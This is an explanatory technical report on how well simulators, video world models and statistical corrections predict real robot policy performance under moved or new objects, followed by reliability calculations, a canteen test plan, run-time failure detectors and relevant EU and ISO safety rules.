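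A simulation can still rank policies correctly if its errors affect all of them alike. If the simulated sponges are too slippery, every policy loses its grip more often, but the best policy usually stays the best. A drop in performance is the difference between success rates on two tests, so an error cancels out only if it changes both rates equally. If the 3D model of a new sponge has the wrong friction, the error affects only the test with that sponge, so the measured drop includes the full error.

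### What the usual measures show

Most validation studies report the Pearson correlation r between real and simulated scores. This correlation is 1 whenever the scores form a rising straight line when plotted against each other, so a simulator that halves every success rate or subtracts 20 points from each would still have r = 1.

Many studies also report the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which measures how serious the ranking errors are. For each policy, it takes the largest gap in real success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator puts in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these gaps over all policies. Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 60% and 50% of real trials and in 40%, 20% and 30% of simulated ones. The simulator swaps the last two, whose real success rates differ by 10 points, so the MMRV is (0 + 10 + 10)/3, or about 7 points. Studies usually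 write this as 0.07.

A simulator can score well on both measures and still give the wrong success rates and the wrong drop in success from ordinary to shifted scenes. To check the drop, a tester has to run both kinds of scene in simulation and on the real robot.

### REALM's copy of a real robot

*REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated and real tests for several kinds of change. It simulated the DROID robot, a single Franka arm with standard cameras that many laboratories use, and implemented 14 of the 22 changes in the ★-Gen taxonomy plus a change of lighting.

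The first problem was the control gap: the same commands move a real arm and a simulated one differently. The team rewrote the simulated controller to match the real one. This left 14 unknown numbers, for the friction and motor inertia of the seven joints. They replayed three recorded movements of the real arm in the simulator and searched for the values that minimised

L = Σ ‖q_real − q_sim‖²

Here q is the list of seven joint angles, and the sum covers every time step of the three recordings. After this adjustment, the simulated arm followed the recorded paths much more closely.

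The second problem is that simulated images never look quite like real ones. The team replayed one movement in both settings and compared π0's attention maps, which show how much weight the policy gives to each part of the image. The similarity was 0.85 out of 1, which is hard to judge without knowing how similar the maps would be for two unrelated scenes.

They then built a simulated counterpart of a new scene in their laboratory and ran nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated trials, covering three policies, seven tasks and five visual and behavioural changes. The real and simulated scores, which include partial credit, correlated strongly overall and under each change (p < 0.001 in every case). They were also close to equal.

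How close the scores are to that line matters more than the correlation. If the simulator gets the scores right in both ordinary and changed scenes, it must also get the drops between them right, apart from chance. The correlation under a single change is weaker evidence, because it could exist just because some tasks are easier than others in both simulation and reality. A small p-value shows that the real and simulated scores are related, but not that a simulated drop of 12 points means a real drop of 12 points. Chance also matters a lot, because 800 pairs spread evenly over 105 combinations of policy, task and change leave fewer than eight per combination, too few to measure a drop for one policy on one task.

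In the full simulated benchmark, with ten tasks and about 4,000 trials per policy, moving the object lowered the average score of both π0 and π0-FAST by 0.12 out of 1. This was the second-largest effect of the 15 changes, and replacing the object with an unseen one had the largest. Sedlacek and colleagues rank the changes by a measure that treats rises and drops alike, the root mean squared deviation (RMSD) from the ordinary score:

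RMSD = √(average of (changed score − ordinary score)²)

The RMSD averages squared differences over all policies and tasks, so chance alone makes it positive. Each score is an average of 25 trials, and if individual trial scores have a standard deviation of 0.35, a change with no effect would give an RMSD of about 0.1. The purely visual changes had values of at least 0.12, so the mildest of them may have had little effect. The top of the ranking is more convincing, although the real trials covered only 5 of the 15 changes.

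### Copying a scene from a video

REALM simulates one type of robot in a set of prepared scenes, but an engineer may want a copy of a particular kitchen. In *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a person films the scene for two to five minutes, and software turns the video into Gaussian splats, small coloured discs that together reproduce the view from any angle. The software also extracts a solid surface, which the physics engine needs to calculate contacts. Another program generates 3D models of the objects from photographs. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work and usually less than an hour in total.

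The copies look realistic, but at first, tests in them did not rank policies reliably. The team ran the real arm's dynamics with simulated images and found that visual differences caused most of the error. Even missing shadows between objects may have mattered. So the team trained each policy for 1,000 extra steps on a mixture of its original data and about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes. This greatly improved the correlation between simulated and real results, though training for too long reduced it.

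After this extra training, the policy in the simulator is no longer quite the one on the real robot, and the new demonstrations could change how it handles moved or unfamiliar objects. Sedlacek and colleagues avoided this problem by testing policies without any training in simulation. They considered their images good enough and concentrated on the control gap. The two teams therefore disagree about which gap matters more. This may be partly because Jain and colleagues controlled the arm through target joint positions, which they found easier to simulate accurately than joint speeds.

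Jain and colleagues tested four policies in six scenes, with 20 real and 50 simulated trials per policy and scene. The correlation between real and simulated scores averaged 0.9 across the scenes, and the lowest was 0.81. With only four policies, unrelated scores would reach 0.81 about one time in ten, so the result from any one scene is weak evidence. The six results together are good evidence that the simulated copies can rank these policies.

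LIBERO did much worse in the same comparison. Nearly all the policies scored 90% to 95% on it after fine-tuning on it, although their performance on the real robot ranged from poor to good. PolaRiS is clearly better for choosing between policies, but the six scenes did not come in matched ordinary and shifted versions, so the validation supports its rankings more than its measurements of how much a policy's performance drops when the scene is shifted.

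### Three benchmarks and one set of real results

For broader comparisons, developers use RoboArena, a network of real DROID robots in different laboratories. An evaluator runs two policies on the same task without knowing which is which, then judges which did better. RoboArena combines these judgements into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a policy with a 145-point lead would win about 70% of comparisons.

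Wilcox and colleagues compared these scores with results from MESA, and Yang and colleagues compared them with those from RoboLab, where people and language models design simulated scenes from a library of objects. The table lists Elo scores and success rates. The MESA figures are averages over its five suites.

| Policy | RoboArena Elo | MESA, one arm | MESA, two arms | RoboLab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
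| π0.5 | 1594 | 52.0% | 48.7% | 28.0% |
| π0-FAST | 1564 | 35.3% | 39.4% | 15.5% |
| PG-FM | 1527 | 22.8% | 30.4% | not tested |
| π0 | 1449 | 31.7% | 29.6% | 5.0% |
| PG-Bin | 771 | not tested | 18.3% | 3.4% |

PG-Bin is a PaliGemma model that outputs movements as discrete steps. Yang and colleagues call their policy only "PaliGemma", but it is probably PG-Bin, because using PG-Bin's Elo score reproduces the correlation they report.

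The Spearman correlation ρ compares only the order of the policies:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of policies and d is the difference between a policy's two ranks. For the single arm, MESA and RoboArena rank PG-FM and π0 in opposite orders, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Of the 24 possible orders of four policies, four agree with RoboArena at least this well, so a random order has a 17% chance of doing so. For the two-armed robot, all five ranks match and ρ is 1.0, which has a 1 in 120 chance of happening with a random order.

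The perfect match is partly luck, because PG-FM leads π0 by only 0.8 points on the two-armed average, and π0 is ahead on the in-distribution suite alone. The two-armed suite also agreed better with RoboArena than the single-arm suite did, even though RoboArena uses single arms.

RoboLab ranks the four policies that have both scores in the same order as RoboArena, which has a 1 in 24 probability of happening by chance. But the gaps between the policies differ, and the Pearson correlation is only 0.68. In RoboArena, PG-Bin is far behind π0, whereas in RoboLab the two are almost tied and π0.5 is far ahead of both. PolaRiS reached a Pearson correlation of 0.98 with RoboArena, but Jain and colleagues used RoboArena's average progress scores instead of Elo, so the two correlations are not directly comparable.

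These agreements are also not fully independent, because the three benchmarks share most of their policies and use the same real results for comparison. Ranking PG-Bin, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 by when researchers introduced each method would also put them in the right order. A harder test would include policies of similar age and quality, or a new policy that does worse than an old one.

The MESA comparison is between methods rather than finished policies, because RoboArena tests policies trained on real DROID data, while Wilcox and colleagues trained the same designs on MESA's simulated demonstrations. When they ran the real-trained versions of π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 directly in MESA, the policies completed only 0.6%, 0.2% and 1.8% of the intermediate steps, too few to rank them. MESA can therefore help a researcher choose a design, but it can't test a policy already trained for a real robot.

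RoboArena can't validate the size of a drop either. As Sedlacek and colleagues note, it does not vary one factor at a time, and its scenes change often. This limits what we can conclude from RoboLab's own test of new positions, which used two simple tasks with a banana. Yang and colleagues placed the objects at random within 10, 20 or 30 cm of their usual positions:

| Policy | 10 cm | 20 cm | 30 cm |
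|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 95% | 95% | 62.5% |
| π0-FAST | 55% | 40% | 35% |
| π0 | 22.5% | 20% | 17.5% |

π0.5 lost about a third of its successes between 20 and 30 cm. Success was most likely about half a metre from the robot's base, so some of the loss may come from objects that were hard to reach. The match with RoboArena supports the order of the three policies in this table, but not a prediction that the real π0.5 would lose 32.5 points.

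### Video models as simulators

Using a learned video model can avoid much of the work of building a scene. The model generates the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's commands. The policy responds to the generated images with new commands, and the cycle repeats. A person or another model then judges the finished video.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) checks this method on unfamiliar objects. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team adapted the Veo 2 video model to a two-armed ALOHA 2 robot and used an AI image editor to alter photographs of real scenes. Edits added a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy as a distractor, or a new object for the robot to handle, such as a pink brush or a toy elephant. The team then recreated the edited scenes with real objects. The validation took more than 1,600 real trials, including those in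 ordinary scenes.

For the best policy, the video model correctly predicted that a new target object would lower the success rate most, followed by the cloth and then the distractors. Across the types of change, r was 0.86 and the MMRV was 0.06. But the predicted success rates were too low, so the relative effects were more trustworthy than the rates. In the generated videos, the policy often went to a familiar object instead of the new one, such as a banana when the instruction named the brush.

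The results are less useful for comparing policies on new objects, because all the policies did badly on them. Several of the objects were also of new kinds, so the test was closer to a category shift than an instance shift. Starting positions varied in the ordinary tests, but the team did not run a separate test with objects in new positions.

Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) reported a much closer match with real rankings in *RoboWorld*. They trained a video model on DROID, started it from the first images of RoboArena trials, and generated 4,186 videos with eight policies. GPT-4o scored each video from 0 to 5, and the policies' average scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 with the RoboArena leaderboard. The whole run took about 100 GPU-hours on H100s. This is strong evidence that the method can reproduce the overall ranking, but it does not isolate the effect of moving or replacing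 an object.

Other video models have done worse. Jain and colleagues tested Ctrl-World, an open model, and found that it often hallucinated when the robot touched objects. Its MMRV was 0.22, which means it misranked policies whose real scores were far apart. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) reports that the models it used for comparison often overestimated success, the opposite of Veo's error. Testers therefore can't assume that video models always underestimate success or always overestimate it. *GigaWorld-1* also examines whether the generated physics stays realistic when objects have a new appearance or belong to a new category, but the changes it lists do not include new object positions.

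Simulated tests that matched real results for past policies may not do so for the next one. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a video model tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits errors in the generated video. New object positions and new objects can easily create such situations, because the video model may not have learned what should happen in them either.

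### Correcting the simulator with real trials

Instead of trusting a simulator, a tester can measure its error in a few real trials and correct for it. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* does this with a method called SureSim. The tester draws a large number of scenes at random, runs all of them in simulation, and repeats a random selection on the real robot. The estimate of the real success rate is

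estimate = average of f over all scenes + average of (Y − f) over the repeated scenes

where f is the simulated result for a scene and Y the real one. The second average is the correction. Suppose the policy succeeds in 74% of 1,000 simulated scenes. In the 50 that the tester repeats, it succeeds in 70% of the simulated trials and 60% of the real ones. The estimate is 74 + (60 − 70) = 64%. The real trials alone would have given 60%, but the policy also did worse than usual in those 50 scenes in simulation, which suggests that they were harder than average.

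With enough simulated trials, almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the correction, which is based on the difference between the real result Y and the simulated result f. The method therefore saves real trials only if Y − f varies less than Y. If the real and simulated results vary equally, their correlation across scenes has to be above 0.5. Achieving this is much harder than ranking policies, because the simulator has to predict which scenes a particular policy will fail in.

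The SureSim team first tested a policy that had learned to put a tomato on a plate. They tried it on other objects, drawn from about 120 real ones, mostly toy kitchen items, and averaged the results for each object over five positions. Real and simulated scores correlated at 0.72. With 60 real objects and 700 additional simulated ones, the average width of the 90% confidence interval shrank from 0.187 to 0.16. SureSim needed over 25% fewer real trials than it would have taken to get an equally narrow interval from real trials alone.

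They then fine-tuned π0 on seven objects and tested it on new combinations of object and position. With four positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the method saved more than 20% of the real trials. Without the fourth position, where the policy did worse, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the method saved no trials. This suggests that the simulator could be used to distinguish a hard position from easier ones, but not to predict which objects would be difficult. π0 also did well at the other three positions, which left less variation to predict.

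SureSim's statistical guarantee assumes the scenes are random draws from the situations the claim is about. If the claim is about the kitchens where the robot will work, the real trials must use a random sample of objects and positions from those kitchens. The team could not fully meet this condition because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists. They took the additional simulated objects from a separate library and removed those unlike anything in the real set.

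Measuring a drop also requires a separate correction for each test. In the example at the start of this section, the simulator's ID rate for policy A is 20 points too low. Its simulated rate for new positions already matches the real rate of 50%, so adding the same 20 points would wrongly raise it to 70%. The tester can't detect this error from real trials in the ordinary positions alone, and needs some real trials in the new positions too.

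## What can these tests say about reliability before deployment?

Someone who buys a robot for a kitchen wants to know how often it will succeed there. The tests give a separate success rate for each condition, and every kitchen mixes the conditions in its own proportions. The overall success rate is therefore a weighted average,

R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

where s is the policy's success rate under one condition and w is the share of attempts that happen under it. The shares add up to 1.

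The Clean Dish results that Zhang and colleagues obtained on the ALOHA robot show how much the shares matter. Suppose a kitchen has the following mix:

| Condition | Share of attempts | π0 | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known objects, positions as in training | 70% | 87% | 86% |
| Known objects, new positions | 20% | 85% | 36% |
| New objects, new positions | 10% | 81% | 12% |
| Weighted average | | 86% | 69% |

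π0 and ACT practically tie in the ID test, but in this kitchen π0 would succeed 17 points more often. With 50 trials behind each rate, the margin of error on that difference is about 10 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

The buyer has to estimate the shares, and a wrong estimate changes ACT's average much more than π0's. Moving 10% of attempts from the first row to the third lowers π0's average by 0.6 percentage points and ACT's by 7.4. With shares of 20%, 30% and 50%, π0 would succeed in 83% of attempts and ACT in 34%. A buyer who can't predict how people will use the kitchen therefore has a good reason to prefer a policy with similar success rates in all the tests.

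### What the average leaves out

The average covers only tested conditions. The table has no row for a new sponge in the old one's position, which may be one of the most common changes in a real kitchen. Testers may not have thought of other conditions, such as a wet plate. If untested conditions make up 5% of attempts, π0's overall success rate could be anywhere from 82%, if it always fails under them, to 87%, if it always succeeds.

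It is also hard to predict which conditions matter. Vincent and colleagues changed the colours of objects or surroundings in five simulated tasks. The policies did much worse in two tasks and about as well as before in the other three, with no obvious reason for the difference. On a real robot, the researchers tested a policy that had learned to pour ice from a red cup on an otherwise empty table. It succeeded in 38 of 50 trials with other objects on the table, but in only 4 of 50 when one of those objects was also red.

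A success rate also gives every failure the same weight. Suppose policy A fails in 14% of attempts, always by stopping short, and each failure takes someone a minute to deal with. Policy B fails in only 5%, but one in five of its failures breaks a plate and takes half an hour to deal with, while the others take a minute. A's failures take up an average of 0.14 minutes per attempt, and B's take up 0.04 × 1 + 0.01 × 30 = 0.34 minutes. B succeeds more often, but its failures take up more than twice as much time, so a buyer needs to know what happened in the failed trials as well as how many there were.

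### Long runs and rare failures

A success rate that seems high for one attempt can be too low for a robot that repeats the task all day. If attempts are independent, a policy with success rate s completes ten in a row with probability s¹⁰, and its first failure comes on average at attempt 1/(1 − s).

| Success per attempt | Ten successes in a row | Average attempt of first failure |
|---|---|---|
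| 81% | 12% | 5 |
| 87% | 25% | 8 |
| 95% | 60% | 20 |
| 99% | 90% | 100 |

At π0's 81% with new objects in new positions, a person would have to step in about once every five plates.

Real attempts are often not independent, because the robot may use the same sponge all day. In the extreme case, a policy might always succeed with 81% of sponges and always fail with the rest. It would then complete ten plates in a row on 81% of days and none on the others. The average success rate is the same as with independent attempts, but a kitchen would have to plan for the two cases very differently. If attempts were independent, trying again after a failure would raise the success rate from 81% to 96%, but it would not help a policy that always fails with that day's sponge.

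Proving that failures are rare takes many trials. If the true failure rate is f, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate compatible with a perfect record at 95% confidence. For 50 trials, that rate is 5.8%, so a policy that never failed in a typical robot test could still fail about once in 17 attempts. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, or about 470 with one failure. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, which is 50 hours of testing at one minute per trial.

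These trials must also have the same mix of conditions as the kitchen. If 300 trials all succeed but only 30 of them involve new objects in new positions, the failure rate for that combination could still be nearly 10%.

### A test plan for one site

These calculations suggest how a canteen could test a plate-wiping robot before putting it to work.

1. **List the objects and positions.** Staff photograph the counter at random times for two weeks and record which plates and sponges are there and where they are. The counts give the shares for the weighted average.
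2. **Hold some out.** The developer records demonstrations with some of the plates and sponges on part of the counter. The tester keeps the rest for the two-by-two design. The held-out objects stand in for whatever the canteen buys next year.
3. **Fix the rules.** Before the first trial, the tester writes down how to draw the starting scenes, how many trials to run in each of the four cells and what result counts as a pass.
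4. **Report every cell.** The report gives the worst cell as well as the weighted average, since ACT's 69% in the example above conceals a condition in which it nearly always fails.
5. **State the range.** The result applies to the listed types of plate and sponge, the marked part of the counter, the usual lighting and one version of the policy.

The pass mark has to be higher than the success rate the canteen needs, because a policy can exceed its true success rate in a test by chance. Vincent and colleagues compare the requirement with a 95% lower confidence bound on the success rate. In the ice-pouring test, 38 successes in 50 trials gave a lower bound of 64%, which is enough for a user who requires 60%. With the extra red object, the bound was 3.5%, so they suggest the developer might retrain the policy with data from that setting and test it again.

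By the usual binomial calculation, a policy must succeed in at least 37 of 50 trials to meet a 60% requirement, and in at least 45 to meet an 80% requirement. A policy with a true success rate of 90% would reach 45 only about 62% of the time. More trials make a good policy less likely to fail by chance. With 100 trials, the pass mark for the 80% requirement is 87, and the same policy would reach it 88% of the time.

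If the policy has to pass in every cell, the chance of accepting one that falls short in any cell is at most 5%. However, if a developer studies the failures and retrains the policy, the same sponges no longer count as held-out objects, so the second test needs new ones. The canteen should also test again if someone moves a camera or rearranges the room, even if the plates stay the same.

### Detecting failures while the robot works

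A test before deployment predicts how often a policy will fail, but not which attempts will fail. A run-time failure detector is designed to recognize a failing attempt as it happens, so the robot can stop or ask for help.

*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) describes a way to detect failures by making small random changes to the policy and checking whether its output changes. If the training data strongly determine what to do in a scene, slightly different versions of the policy should output nearly the same movement. In an unfamiliar scene, their outputs are more likely to differ.

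The method, PFD, replaces selected weight matrices W of the policy with

W + (σ/√d) · A · Bᵀ

where d is the number of inputs to the matrix, σ sets the size of the change, and A and B are narrow matrices of random numbers. Lee and Har used four altered versions of π0.5 alongside the original and kept them the same throughout a trial. All five get the same images, instruction and starting noise. The detector calculates the variance of each number in the action chunk across the five versions, averages these variances over the whole chunk, and then averages the result over the last five chunks. If this score exceeds a threshold, it raises an alarm. The robot carries out only the original policy's movements.

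To set the threshold, Lee and Har took 50 successful trials in ordinary LIBERO scenes, noted the highest score in each, and chose the 49th smallest of these 50 values. A new successful trial from the same kind of scene then has about a 2 in 51 chance, or 4%, of causing a false alarm. This method, called conformal prediction, guarantees that rate only if the new trials are statistically similar to the original 50, so the guarantee no longer holds once someone moves or replaces the objects.

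They measured what happens then in 6,000 trials on LIBERO-PRO. The measure below, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen failed trial gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. These are averages over the four LIBERO suites:

| Detector | New positions | New surroundings | New appearance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFD | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
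| ACE | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Action sampling | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| RND | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| PCA-KMeans | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Action sampling and ACE run the unaltered policy several times with different starting noise and measure how much its movements vary. RND and PCA-KMeans measure how unfamiliar the policy's internal signals are.

PFD has the best average, but it did poorly in one of the most important cases, when objects in LIBERO-Object traded places. π0.5 succeeded in 21% of those trials, and PFD's AUROC was 0.64. Three of the other detectors did worse than guessing. This may be because a policy heading for a memorized place has little uncertainty, so its altered versions head there too. The high scores for new appearance are also less certain, because π0.5 rarely failed in some of those tests, such as LIBERO-Spatial, where it failed in 11 of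 500 trials.

Lee and Har report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, but they do not report false alarms separately. PFD averaged 76%, so its miss rate and false-alarm rate add up to 48%. The two rates add up to 77% for the LIBERO-Object swaps, and guessing would give 100%.

Suppose a failure detector misses 24% of failures and raises false alarms on 24% of successes, and the policy succeeds in 81% of attempts. Out of 100 attempts, the detector would catch about 14 of the 19 failures but also interrupt about 19 of the 81 attempts that would have succeeded. Unnoticed failures would drop from 19 to about 5, but more than half of the alarms would be false.

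On a real robot, Lee and Har trained π0.5 to put a green cup in a box and tested the detectors with a black cup. Across 30 successful and 20 failed trials, PFD had a balanced accuracy of 82.5%. That could mean anything from no false alarms and seven missed failures to nine false alarms and one missed failure. RND scored 91%, perhaps because unfamiliar signals are a better warning sign when the robot has only one task. Because the test used only one new cup, it can't show which detector would be better for new objects in general.

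PFD needs no training, but someone has to choose σ. The best value was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on the real robot, where 0.3 made the detector worse than guessing. Lee and Har chose σ using trials that included failures, so a site would need to record some failures too.

An earlier detector, *SAFE* (2025), needs many more trials. It trains a small network on successful and failed trials to predict failure from the policy's internal signals. *SAFE* used 30 successful and 30 failed trials for each of 13 real-robot tasks, 780 in total, and held out three tasks to test whether the detector works on tasks it was not trained on. In simulation, its two versions had average AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.78 on held-out tasks, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative.

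PFD's score of 0.87 does not show that it is better than SAFE, because neither study compared the two detectors directly. Lee and Har tested a different policy on changed versions of known tasks, while the SAFE team tested on new tasks. SAFE is clearly faster, adding less than a millisecond to each decision, whereas PFD has to run several versions of the policy.

Newer detectors still have the problem with false alarms. *FailureSpot* (2026) also sets its threshold using successful trials of known tasks, and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes that the guarantee depends on the new trials being statistically interchangeable with the calibration trials. *SAFECAST* (2026), which builds on SAFE for changed conditions, describes the trade-off in setting the threshold, where a higher one causes fewer false alarms but may miss more failures. The canteen could run its chosen detector during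 the site test, with no extra trials, and count the false alarms and missed failures in each cell.

### What safety rules ask for

Robot safety rules are mainly about preventing harm. Under the general requirements of the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the manufacturer must carry out a risk assessment that determines the machine's limits, including its intended use and foreseeable misuse, and estimates how likely and how severe an injury would be. The requirements do not set a minimum success rate or specify a test with moved or replaced objects. A site test could provide evidence for the risk assessment, but a count of successes would not be enough without a record of what happened in the failures.

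Some of the requirements concern events that a robot policy can cause. The European Union asks manufacturers to take particular care that a machine does not drop or eject a piece it is holding. Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that operate with some autonomy must stay within their defined task and movement space. Article 3 does not define "self-evolving", so its definitions do not settle whether the term includes a policy that no longer learns after installation.

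According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a third party must assess certain higher-risk products, including safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. A failure detector could fall into this category if it met that description and a company sold it separately to protect people. A detector that only prevents broken plates would not be a safety component.

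ISO (2025), the international standards organization, revised ISO 10218-1, its standard for industrial robots. One annex describes how to test the force a robot arm can exert, and another describes how to test its stopping time and distance. The table of contents lists no test of how often a robot completes a task. The standard excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public, so it would not cover a household robot. The second part of ISO 10218 covers complete robot applications, including their integration and commissioning, the stage at which a site test would naturally take place.

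The European rules are also changing under an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The law exempts machinery from the AI Act's own technical obligations for high-risk systems (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*). The European Commission must instead add those requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they should apply by 2 August 2028 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). The main obligations include risk management, technical documentation, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents (Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, 2026). The department's list doesn't specifically include testing with new objects or positions, but a manufacturer could use such a test as part of its risk management.
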